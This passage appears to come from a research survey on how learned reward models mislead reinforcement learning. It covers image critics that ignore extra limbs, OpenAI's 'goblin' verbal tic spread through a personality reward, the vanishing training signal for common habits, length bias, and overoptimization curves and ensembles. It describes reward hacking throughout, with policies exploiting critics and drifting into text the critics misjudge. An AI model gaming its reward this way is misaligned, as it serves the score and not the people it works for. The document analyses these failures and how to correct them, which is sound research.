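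During training, the generator makes several pictures for each prompt and the critic scores them. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes pictures with positive rescaled scores more likely. If four pictures score 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, their rescaled scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so gaps of a hundredth of a point have a large effect. An artifact therefore matters only if its effect on the score is noticeable next to the other differences in the group. If all four pictures get the same score, the generator learns nothing from them.

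### Four rewards and the same faults

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that builds a picture piece by piece, for about 3,000 updates per setting on prompts from *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). They tested four rewards. One was HPS, another was an object detector called Grounding DINO, and a third combined the two. The fourth was ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

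Each reward affected the images differently. Under HPS, colours became unnaturally strong, and all the quality measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 updates. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes built around one object. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports missing or simplified backgrounds when the reward only checks for the requested objects.

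The structural faults appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show impossible tennis rackets, people with extra limbs, and a human body with a bear's head.

Reinforcement learning may not have introduced most of these faults. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the realism of pictures from the smaller Janus-Pro, which has about a billion parameters, at 0.36 before training and between 0.41 and 0.48 afterwards. A separate measure of how faithfully pictures match reality stayed within 0.02 of its starting value. For the seven-billion-parameter version, realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 after training with HPS but rose slightly with ORM. These figures suggest that training with these critics mostly left artifacts in place, and that HPS on the larger model was the clearest case of harm.

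### A test with 202 pairs

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures to test the critics directly. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one contained an artifact. The table shows how often each critic gave the clean picture the higher score. Accuracy counts a tie as half a correct answer.

| Critic | What it measures | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
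|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and match with the prompt | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | Match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | Beauty | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
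| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

Random guessing on every pair would usually score between 43% and 57%. HPS and DeQA fall within that range. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA fall below it, so they tended to give the flawed pictures higher scores, because of either the flaws or something that often accompanied them. Training an image generator to raise either score could make artifacts more common.

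The scores tie because a chair with a fifth leg is still a chair, so detecting chairs doesn't require penalizing the extra leg. For one prompt, a bird above a pair of scissors, Grounding DINO gave both pictures 1.0 and ORM gave both 0.0.

Grounding DINO and HPS have similar accuracies for different reasons. Grounding DINO seldom scored the two pictures differently, but when it did, it scored the clean one higher in 46 of 59 cases (78%). HPS always scored one picture higher, but which one had almost nothing to do with the artifact. Under GRPO, Grounding DINO therefore mostly provides no pressure to remove the artifact, while HPS provides pressure in nearly random directions.

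As with Progressive GAN's discriminator, low accuracy doesn't prove that a reward model is insensitive to artifacts, because the pictures in a pair also differ in other ways, such as colour. But GRPO also compares different pictures generated from the same prompt, so the test is a reasonable guide to the pressure on a generator during training.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, isolated the faults better. They had an image model edit a good picture to introduce one error, such as a shadow pointing towards the light or a misspelled sign, and people checked the result. They then gave both versions to four leading vision-language models. When the models rated each picture alone, the error left the score unchanged in 32–56% of cases, depending on the model and its instructions. Sometimes a model's written explanation mentioned the error but its score did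 not fall.

### Why preference models miss a third arm

These critics were trained for other tasks. Grounding DINO was trained to locate objects, and HPS to predict which picture people prefer overall. HPS is fairly good at predicting human preferences, with an accuracy that Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured at 73% in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, well above its 53% on the artifact pairs.

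None of the critics learned from matched pairs of clean and flawed versions of the same scene. In such pairs, the flaw would be the only difference that could explain why one picture is better. In an ordinary comparison, a picture with an extra finger may still win because it has better lighting. The critic then learns to reward better lighting and possibly to ignore extra fingers.

ImageReward is a partial exception, which may explain why it did best. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had annotators rank four to nine pictures generated from the same prompt. The instructions gave Spider-Man with more than two legs as an example of an error, and usually treated such errors as more serious than a poor match with the prompt. Annotators could also tick a box for body problems, which they did for about 21% of the images. But the reward model trained only on the rankings, so a marked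 problem affected it only if the annotator also ranked the picture lower.

Even so, ImageReward's 68% on artifacts is close to its 65% on ordinary preferences, and the annotators agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. Noise in human rankings may therefore limit this kind of critic even when the instructions mention bodies.

A newer preference model, *HPSv3++* (2026), was trained partly on comparisons between pictures from the same generator. Annotators judged prompt-following separately from visual quality, which included plausible anatomy and the absence of obvious AI artifacts. The model matched 79% of the quality judgements in its own test set. That set covers much more than artifacts, so testing the model on the 202 pairs would be a useful check.

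With a single overall score, a gain in beauty can also make up for a loss elsewhere. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on preference scores alone. When they used their own preference model, the pictures stayed at least as attractive but increasingly left out things the prompt requested.

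Combining critics helps only if at least one of them penalizes the fault. Hong and colleagues got steadier improvements from training on HPS and Grounding DINO together than on either alone, but the colours remained too strong and the artifacts persisted. Their test suggests this happened because Grounding DINO scored both images equally in 71% of the pairs, where the combined score would follow HPS, whose accuracy was close to chance. Ensembles of language reward models have the same weakness when their members share an error.

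### A critic made by rewriting a question

Hong and colleagues' repair, ArtifactReward, is a second critic for the fault that the first one misses, much like the spectral discriminator for GANs. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, without changing its weights. The model receives a picture and a question about whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. If p_yes and p_no are the probabilities it gives to the two answers, the score is

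p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

With probabilities of 0.2 for yes and 0.6 for no, the picture scores 0.75.

The researchers improved the question automatically, using about 200 labelled pictures. They start with a simple question and find pictures that the model misclassifies. A language model then suggests what went wrong and writes new versions of the question, and the versions that best fit the labels go into the next round. One resulting prompt covers irregular lighting, misplaced objects and badly blended edges, but excludes deliberate artistic effects. *ArtifactLens* (2026) also found that a few hundred labels are enough to adapt a vision-language model to this task.

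ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on two, an accuracy of 80%. That figure would be too high if some of the pictures used to tune the question were also in the test, so the training results are more informative. The table shows GPT-4o's average realism ratings, where higher is better. The last row uses the combination of four rewards from *T2I-R1*.

| Reward | Smaller model | Smaller model with ArtifactReward | Larger model | Larger model with ArtifactReward |
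|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| *T2I-R1* | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons. Janus-Pro could evidently make more realistic pictures once a critic rewarded them, so the earlier rewards were at least partly responsible for the lack of realism. Aesthetic quality fell modestly, with the rating dropping from 0.61 to 0.55 with HPS on the smaller model.

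The ratings don't show how much of the gain came from fewer extra limbs. ArtifactReward also toned down the excessive colours, which would make a picture look more realistic even with its limbs unchanged. GPT-4o may also miss artifacts. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 vision-language models whether pictures contained a clearly visible artifact. People found essentially all of the artifacts, but OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 found only 5%. Having people count the faults in Janus-Pro's pictures before and after the repair would give a clearer answer.

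### What a frozen artifact critic might miss next

ArtifactReward is a frozen critic, so faults that Qwen tends not to detect could replace Janus-Pro's current artifacts, much as one set of artifacts replaced another in Pathak and Dufour's StyleGAN2s.

The generator could also avoid difficult subjects by hiding hands behind backs or leaving backgrounds empty, which would give a critic little to penalize. False alarms would add to the incentive to avoid anything a critic might penalize. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 99% of the artifacts but also reported one in about half of the real photographs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised no false alarms on real photographs but found only 48% of the artifacts. A generator trained with a critic like Gemini might stop producing harmless details that look suspicious.

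The instruction to excuse deliberate artistic effects is another possible loophole. A distorted body may pass as intentional in a surreal painting, so the generator could raise its score by making its pictures more stylised. The higher realism ratings suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale in these experiments, but it might with longer training.

A frozen critic can also become less informative as the pictures change. In an experiment in *HPSv3++*, a generator's pictures grew more alike during training, and the standard deviation of an older preference model's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82. GRPO magnifies whatever differences remain, including random errors. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) instead keeps updating the critic during training, as in a GAN.

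### Comparing new pictures with the frozen base model's

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev using a preference model, a checklist of what the prompt asked for and, for strict prompts, a checklist of unwanted additions. They examined 205 of the trained model's failures and found two recurring faults. The model added garbled text nobody had requested, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They then added checks for these faults.

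Garbled text is wrong in any picture, so a vision-language model can check for it in a single image. The drift towards photographs is harder to judge that way, because an illustration can have realistic light and texture, and there is no fixed point at which it has too much of either. Ban and colleagues therefore used the frozen base model, FLUX.2-dev before this training, to make a picture from the same prompt. The vision-language model then judged which of the two was more photorealistic, or whether they were equally so.

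The base model's picture for the same prompt provides the missing standard. Because both pictures have the same subject, a difference in style is more likely to come from training. The comparison also reveals a trait that all the new pictures share, much as comparison with real images does for a discriminator.

Vision-language models also judge pictures more reliably in pairs. In Khan and colleagues' tests, they failed to choose the clean picture in 18–36% of side-by-side comparisons, whereas 32–56% of errors left individual ratings unchanged. But comparison also made them more likely to prefer one of two equally good pictures. The order of the pictures can also affect the choice, so Ban and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, tested the effect on training by using the same judge in different ways. According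 to a separate preference model, a generator trained on comparisons in both orders had a win rate over its base model 10.2 percentage points higher than one trained on individual ratings.

Ban and colleagues used their checks as a veto. If a check finds a fault, a positive preference score (say, 1.5 standard deviations above average) becomes zero, while a negative score stays as it is. The generator therefore can't raise its score just by passing the checks. When the researchers instead added the checks to the reward, the trained model beat the base model in 53% of comparisons, against 63% with the veto. This is a reason for caution about ArtifactReward, which does reward pictures for passing.

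The veto removes the reward for drifting but doesn't directly reverse a drift that has already spread. If every picture in a group fails the check, none of them gets a higher reward for looking less like a photograph. The check therefore works best early, while some pictures still have the requested style.

The overall benefit of the checks is uncertain. The model trained without them won 64% of its comparisons, about the same as the model trained with them. Averaging the weights of the two models raised the figure to 66%. In blind human votes, the averaged model was rated 1,202 and the model without checks 1,190, a difference within the margin of error. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the checks and 3% without, which suggests the text check had some effect. Counting how many requested illustrations still came out as photographs would test the other check more directly.

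Comparing a trained model's pictures with its base model's can reveal only what training changed. If the base model also draws a third arm, the two pictures may look equally good or bad. Janus-Pro's realism was already low before reinforcement learning, so many of its distorted bodies probably came from the base model. Detecting those would require a critic that can recognise the fault in a single picture, or a reference picture without the fault.

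## Goblins in ChatGPT's answers: how preference training rewards a verbal habit or fails to correct it

The image critics mostly failed to penalize extra limbs, but a critic used in training ChatGPT gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. The word usually appeared in metaphors, so a problem with a presentation might be called a "file-format goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced this verbal habit to its own training.

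### Word counts and the Nerdy personality

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff began to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

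The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one, called Nerdy, came with an instruction to be a playful mentor. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

The instruction could explain part of this, since a model told to be playful may well mention goblins more often. To check the effect of training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

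This comparison keeps the task the same but not the rest of the answer. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness, so the critic may have rewarded the playfulness rather than the word. The habit could spread either way, because reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a high-scoring answer, including words that didn't raise the score.

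People who judged one answer at a time would have had little reason to object to a goblin. As OpenAI points out, a single goblin can be harmless or even charming, and it becomes a fault only when repeated across many conversations. Mode collapse is similar in that it can't be seen in a single output. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, also say that identifying a tic takes repeated observations. They propose counting both how many answers contain an expression and how many contain it where it doesn't belong. OpenAI's search shows why the second count is needed. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

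*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an AI-risk research institute, describes the case as reward hacking amplified by a feedback loop. The term "reward hacking" fits only loosely, because a single goblin in a Nerdy answer may have been exactly the playfulness the reward was meant to encourage.

### How the habit spread to other settings

Training applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers given without it. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the instruction, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The absolute rates could still differ greatly. If mentions rose from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.1% of the others, both rates would have grown tenfold.

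Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced this kind of spread in small open models. They fine-tuned each model on answers containing the word "goblin" under one system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message), then tested it under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under the others.

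The habit tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model further from its default character. With a prompt called Playful Mentor, the mention rate was 62 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the other prompts. If the same was true of Nerdy, direct transfer would explain only part of the spread in ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues trained the habit with examples, while OpenAI's model learned it from a critic's scores.

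The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI takes some of these examples from its models' own outputs. Once the reward had made "goblin" more common, some of the examples contained the word, and models trained on them used it more readily. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A model can learn the word from such examples even if no critic rewards it.

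Earlier training on goblins may also have helped the habit spread from one prompt to others. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without any system prompt and then trained it again under a particular prompt, the average gap between that prompt and the others shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8.

Penalizing changes in the model's answers under its default prompt contained the habit. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, mentions under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61%.

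### Repairs and the return in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet goblins and gremlins were more common in its answers than in those GPT-5.4 gave without the Nerdy personality.

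Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned any mention of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the words in Codex without changing the model. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* lists phrases that one user still received from ChatGPT, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin."

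*goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small outside test of five GPT models. The writer sampled ten answers from each model with the Codex instructions and ten without. Only 2 of the 100 answers mentioned goblins, which the writer took as evidence against an origin in preference training. Ten answers are too few to show that, because a model that mentions goblins in one answer out of twenty would produce none in ten answers about 60% of the time. OpenAI's figures, by contrast, come from ChatGPT traffic.

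A model that has learned a verbal habit can keep it after the reward for it is removed, because removing the reward doesn't penalize the habit. Once the habit is common, preference training often gives the model no reason to drop it.

### When both answers have the habit

Suppose that a reward model's score for an answer y has two parts:

r(y) = q(y) + w · h(y)

Here q(y) is the quality of the answer apart from the habit, and h(y) is 1 if the answer has the habit and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is how much the habit adds to the critic's score. For goblins, w was in effect positive in the Nerdy reward, and it would have to be negative to discourage them.

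The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores:

r(y1) − r(y2) = q(y1) − q(y2) + w · [h(y1) − h(y2)]

If both answers have the habit, the last bracket is 1 − 1 = 0 and w drops out. The loss is the same whether w is −5, 0 or 5. If the person chose y1, the slope of the loss with respect to w is

−[1 − σ(r(y1) − r(y2))] · [h(y1) − h(y2)]

which is also zero, so training on this pair leaves w unchanged. The rater may detest the habit, but it counts equally against both answers and cannot affect the choice.

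This is a special case of a known property. According to *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), two sets of weights predict the same choices exactly when they give the same score differences between the options compared. An actual reward model doesn't store w as a separate parameter, so it may still learn to reward or penalize goblins from comparisons that involve similar words. Pairs in which both answers mention goblins can't correct what it learned.

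Now suppose that a share p of answers has the habit, independently of each other. A pair is informative about w only if exactly one answer has it. That can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p), so the share of informative pairs is

2p(1 − p)

A pair of answers is informative about the habit only when one answer has it and the other doesn't. If the answers are independent, 50% of pairs are informative when half of all answers have the habit, 18% when 90% do, and about 2% when 99% do. Rare habits also produce few informative pairs, but they do less harm. Two answers to the same question are likely to be more alike than independent ones, since goblins come up more often in some subjects than in others, and that would reduce the share further.

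When two answers from the model both have the habit, its effect on the comparison cancels out. Comparing the model's answers with text that never has the habit avoids this. If 99% of the model's answers have it and no human-written text does, 99% of such pairs differ in the habit and so provide information about it. A discriminator always has this advantage because it is trained to distinguish the model's answers from human-written text.

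But such pairs can also train a critic to reward a verbal tic. People usually preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' trained policy to human-written ones. If all the policy's summaries had contained a tic and the human-written ones had not, a critic trained on those choices could have learned to reward the tic as a sign of a good summary.

### When the whole group has the habit

Even a critic that penalizes the habit may have little effect. The GRPO algorithm scores a group of answers from the same model and subtracts the group's average from each score, so, as *CoRPO* (2025) points out, it measures an answer against the others and not on an absolute scale. Suppose four answers have qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the critic deducts 10 from each for the same tic. The scores are −9, −8, −7 and −6, with an average of −7.5. After the subtraction they become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and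 1.5, the same as they would be with no deduction or with a deduction of 1,000 from each.

If 99% of answers have the tic, every answer will have it in about 92% of groups of eight. In most of the other groups, only one answer lacks it, and the penalty strongly favours that answer. The overall pressure against the tic is therefore weak but not zero.

Subtracting the average is not the root of the problem. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, note that when each answer's reward depends only on that answer, subtracting the average of the others leaves the expected update unchanged and merely reduces noise. Reinforcement learning works by moving probability from some answers to others, so it needs answers that differ. If the policy produces the tic with probability p, the tic contributes wp to the average score. Let p = σ(θ), where θ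 is a number that training can adjust. The slope with respect to θ is then

w · p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25w, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01w, or 25 times less. The same factor, p(1 − p), determines how many training pairs are informative for the reward model. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds the same pattern for pass-or-fail tasks, where GRPO's signal is strongest when half the answers in a group pass.

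Omitting the subtraction can still help when groups are small. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run with pass-or-fail rewards and groups of four, in which 69% of the groups produced no update. Giving every passing answer +1 and every failing answer −1, without the subtraction, raised accuracy by 45.4 percentage points over a version of GRPO. With groups of eight, the advantage was only about four points. When every answer in a group fails, scoring each one −1 shifts probability to answers outside the group. That helps if some of those are correct, but if nearly every answer contains a tic, the probability would mostly shift to other answers with the same tic.

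Developers could instead reward variety within a group directly, but Gao and colleagues show that GRPO cancels much of this reward too. A bonus for each pair of differing answers raises both answers' scores, but it also raises the group average that GRPO subtracts from them. The bonus therefore keeps none of its proper strength in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, restores the full bonus by crediting each answer with what it adds to the group's total. However, a group contains answers to a single prompt, so rewarding variety within it may not prevent a habit like ChatGPT's goblins, which recurred across unrelated conversations.

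### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

A very small preference can make a habit nearly universal. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts. One was the base model, and the other had gone through preference training and other fine-tuning. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the fine-tuned model's.

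The researchers then recruited 400 people, mostly in African countries, to imitate the workforce that AI companies often hire. Participants chose between pairs of abstracts with similar length and content, where one abstract had many more of the overused words. After excluding careless participants, the researchers had 4,039 ratings, and 52.4% of them favored the abstract with more of these words.

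In a Bradley-Terry model, winning 52.4% of the time corresponds to a score difference of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. The penalty for departing from the starting model, with strength β, limits how far the policy can go for this reward. The policy that maximises the score minus the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

e^(r(y)/β)

With β = 0.04, the odds that the model produces the version with more overused words rather than the other rise by a factor of about 11 (e^2.4). Training may stop before this optimum, but the calculation shows how a preference that raters would hardly notice can visibly change a model's vocabulary.

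Correcting such a habit takes far more data once it is common. Distinguishing a 52.4% preference from a coin flip by two standard errors takes about 1,700 pairs in which only one answer has the habit. If half of all answers have it, about 3,500 comparisons will contain that many such pairs, but if 99% have it, about 88,000 are needed. A weak preference early in training can therefore establish a habit that an equally weak dislike later may fail to remove.

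A habit can also become less common during training, while answers still vary in how much they show it. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted dashes used as punctuation and found 10.6 per 1,000 words from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but none from Meta's Llama models, although the base version of Llama 3.1 used about one per 2,000 words. It attributes the difference to preference training. Base and finished models differ in other training too, so neither this comparison nor Juzek and Ward's isolates the effect of the critic.

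### Length as the first widely measured bias

Researchers measured this kind of exaggeration in length before they measured it in most other features. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models with learned rewards on three datasets, and the answers got longer on all three. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

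The researchers then compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. Only 2% of the improvement in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT (58% with the learned reward) and 64% on the conversations (63% with the learned reward). Language models judged these comparisons in place of people and may themselves have favoured longer answers, so the result is better evidence of how the critics treat length than of the answers' quality.

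Length differs in nearly every pair of answers, so a reward model gets plenty of information about it, but the model gives it too much weight. In WebGPT's training data, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. The reward models learned little from most examples, and their confident predictions mostly followed length, even when they were wrong.

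Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward longer answers by balancing the data so that longer answers won as often as shorter ones. This worked well on the technical questions, where the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's and beat those from standard training in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left the reward model barely better than chance, at 52.6% accuracy. On the conversations, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

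### Five surface features and counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, extended the test to five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting were less likely to influence the comparison. They tested three AI judges and four reward models trained on the same public data, and collected human votes on 100 pairs per feature.

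The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Critics preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people mostly did too, so disagreement was lowest for structure. AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two answers used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, and when only one was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. The reward models appear to have turned some of these modest imbalances into stronger preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 on average for the reward models, but −0.12 for people.

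To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, still marking the original chosen answer as better. In the formula above, h(y1) − h(y2) is −1 for every new pair, so each pair pushes w down.

The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, but the new pairs penalized both anyway.

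The answer chosen for rewriting had already lost the original comparison, so the reward model could learn to score it lower partly for its quality and not for the added feature. Pairing the winning answer with a copy that differs only in the habit would give a cleaner signal. Once someone had noticed the goblins, such pairs would be easy to make by searching for the word and substituting a plain one.

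## Ensembles and retraining: two attempts to repair language reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues could correct jargon and vagueness because they knew which features to look for. A policy trained hard against a frozen reward model can also develop habits that nobody would think to test for. When Stiennon and colleagues varied the penalty for departing from the starting model, the policy that moved furthest wrote bizarre summaries. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a work computer also contained "stubbornly postponees", and many samples ended with "pls halp".

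People preferred the policy's summaries more often after light training, but less and less often as training continued. Eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences, so it was rewarding the strange style rather than just failing to penalize it.

This kind of critic was accurate on ordinary summaries. When labellers made small improvements to a summary, the final reward models scored the edited version higher 79–83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the models scored the original higher 93–97% of the time. The comparison is inexact because the bizarre summaries came from training against an earlier reward model. Still, it suggests that a critic can judge familiar text well and unfamiliar text very badly.

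The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the policy's own outputs. For the policy that wrote the bizarre summaries, it was about 250. A typical summary was therefore around e^250, or 10^108, times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model. Labellers would never have seen such text in the starting model's output, so the reward model had no examples of it to learn from.

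### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then trained policies based on GPT-3 against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

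Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. After reinforcement learning, the gold score was approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the initial rise and β governs how strongly the curve bends down. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The score returns to its starting value at e^(α/β), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far. By this formula, a policy that moves 2.7 times the best distance has lost everything it gained, although the small reward model's score has kept rising.

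A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its curve was d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty for moving away from the starting model acted like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to the start but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

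More training data also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit formula for the effect. The paper adds that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of the curve to different kinds of error. Some of a reward model's score is noise, so choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing answers that scored well by chance. This lowers α but would not by itself make quality fall. They attribute most of the fall, and so most of β, to answers unlike the training data, where the score stops tracking quality.

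### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

If each reward model makes its own mistakes on unfamiliar answers, combining several should cancel many of those mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding* (2023). They pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the seed, a number that determined the model's random initial weights and the random sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each of the five as a reward model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task. They did this at each of three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

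Two of the three tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other for answers in a dialogue. In the third, the reward models checked whether a news summary was consistent with its article.

On held-out examples from the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size, average accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models disagreed much more when choosing the best of 64 new summaries. Two models chose the same summary 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% of the time if they came from different runs.

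The researchers also measured how much of an apparent improvement remained when other reward models scored the same summaries. When one of the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score rose by 2.21 on that model's own scale. The gain was 89% as large when scored by models from the same pretraining run, but only 76% as large when scored by models from other runs. A second critic from the same run therefore misses much of what a more independent one would catch. The image detectors that shared an architecture likewise missed many of the same artifacts, but the reward models had the same architecture and preference data even across pretraining runs.

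Eisenstein and colleagues then built two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of the first kind came from a single pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning, while members of the second each came from a different pretraining run. The table shows how often the output chosen with the largest reward models beat one from the starting policy.

| Critic | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
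|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, average score | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, lowest score | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds, average score | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The evaluator was a still larger T5 trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on these preferences, as an evaluator. It too ranked the ensembles above single models on both tasks. For summaries, it clearly ranked ensembles built from different pretraining runs above the other kind, but for dialogue the difference between the two was not significant.

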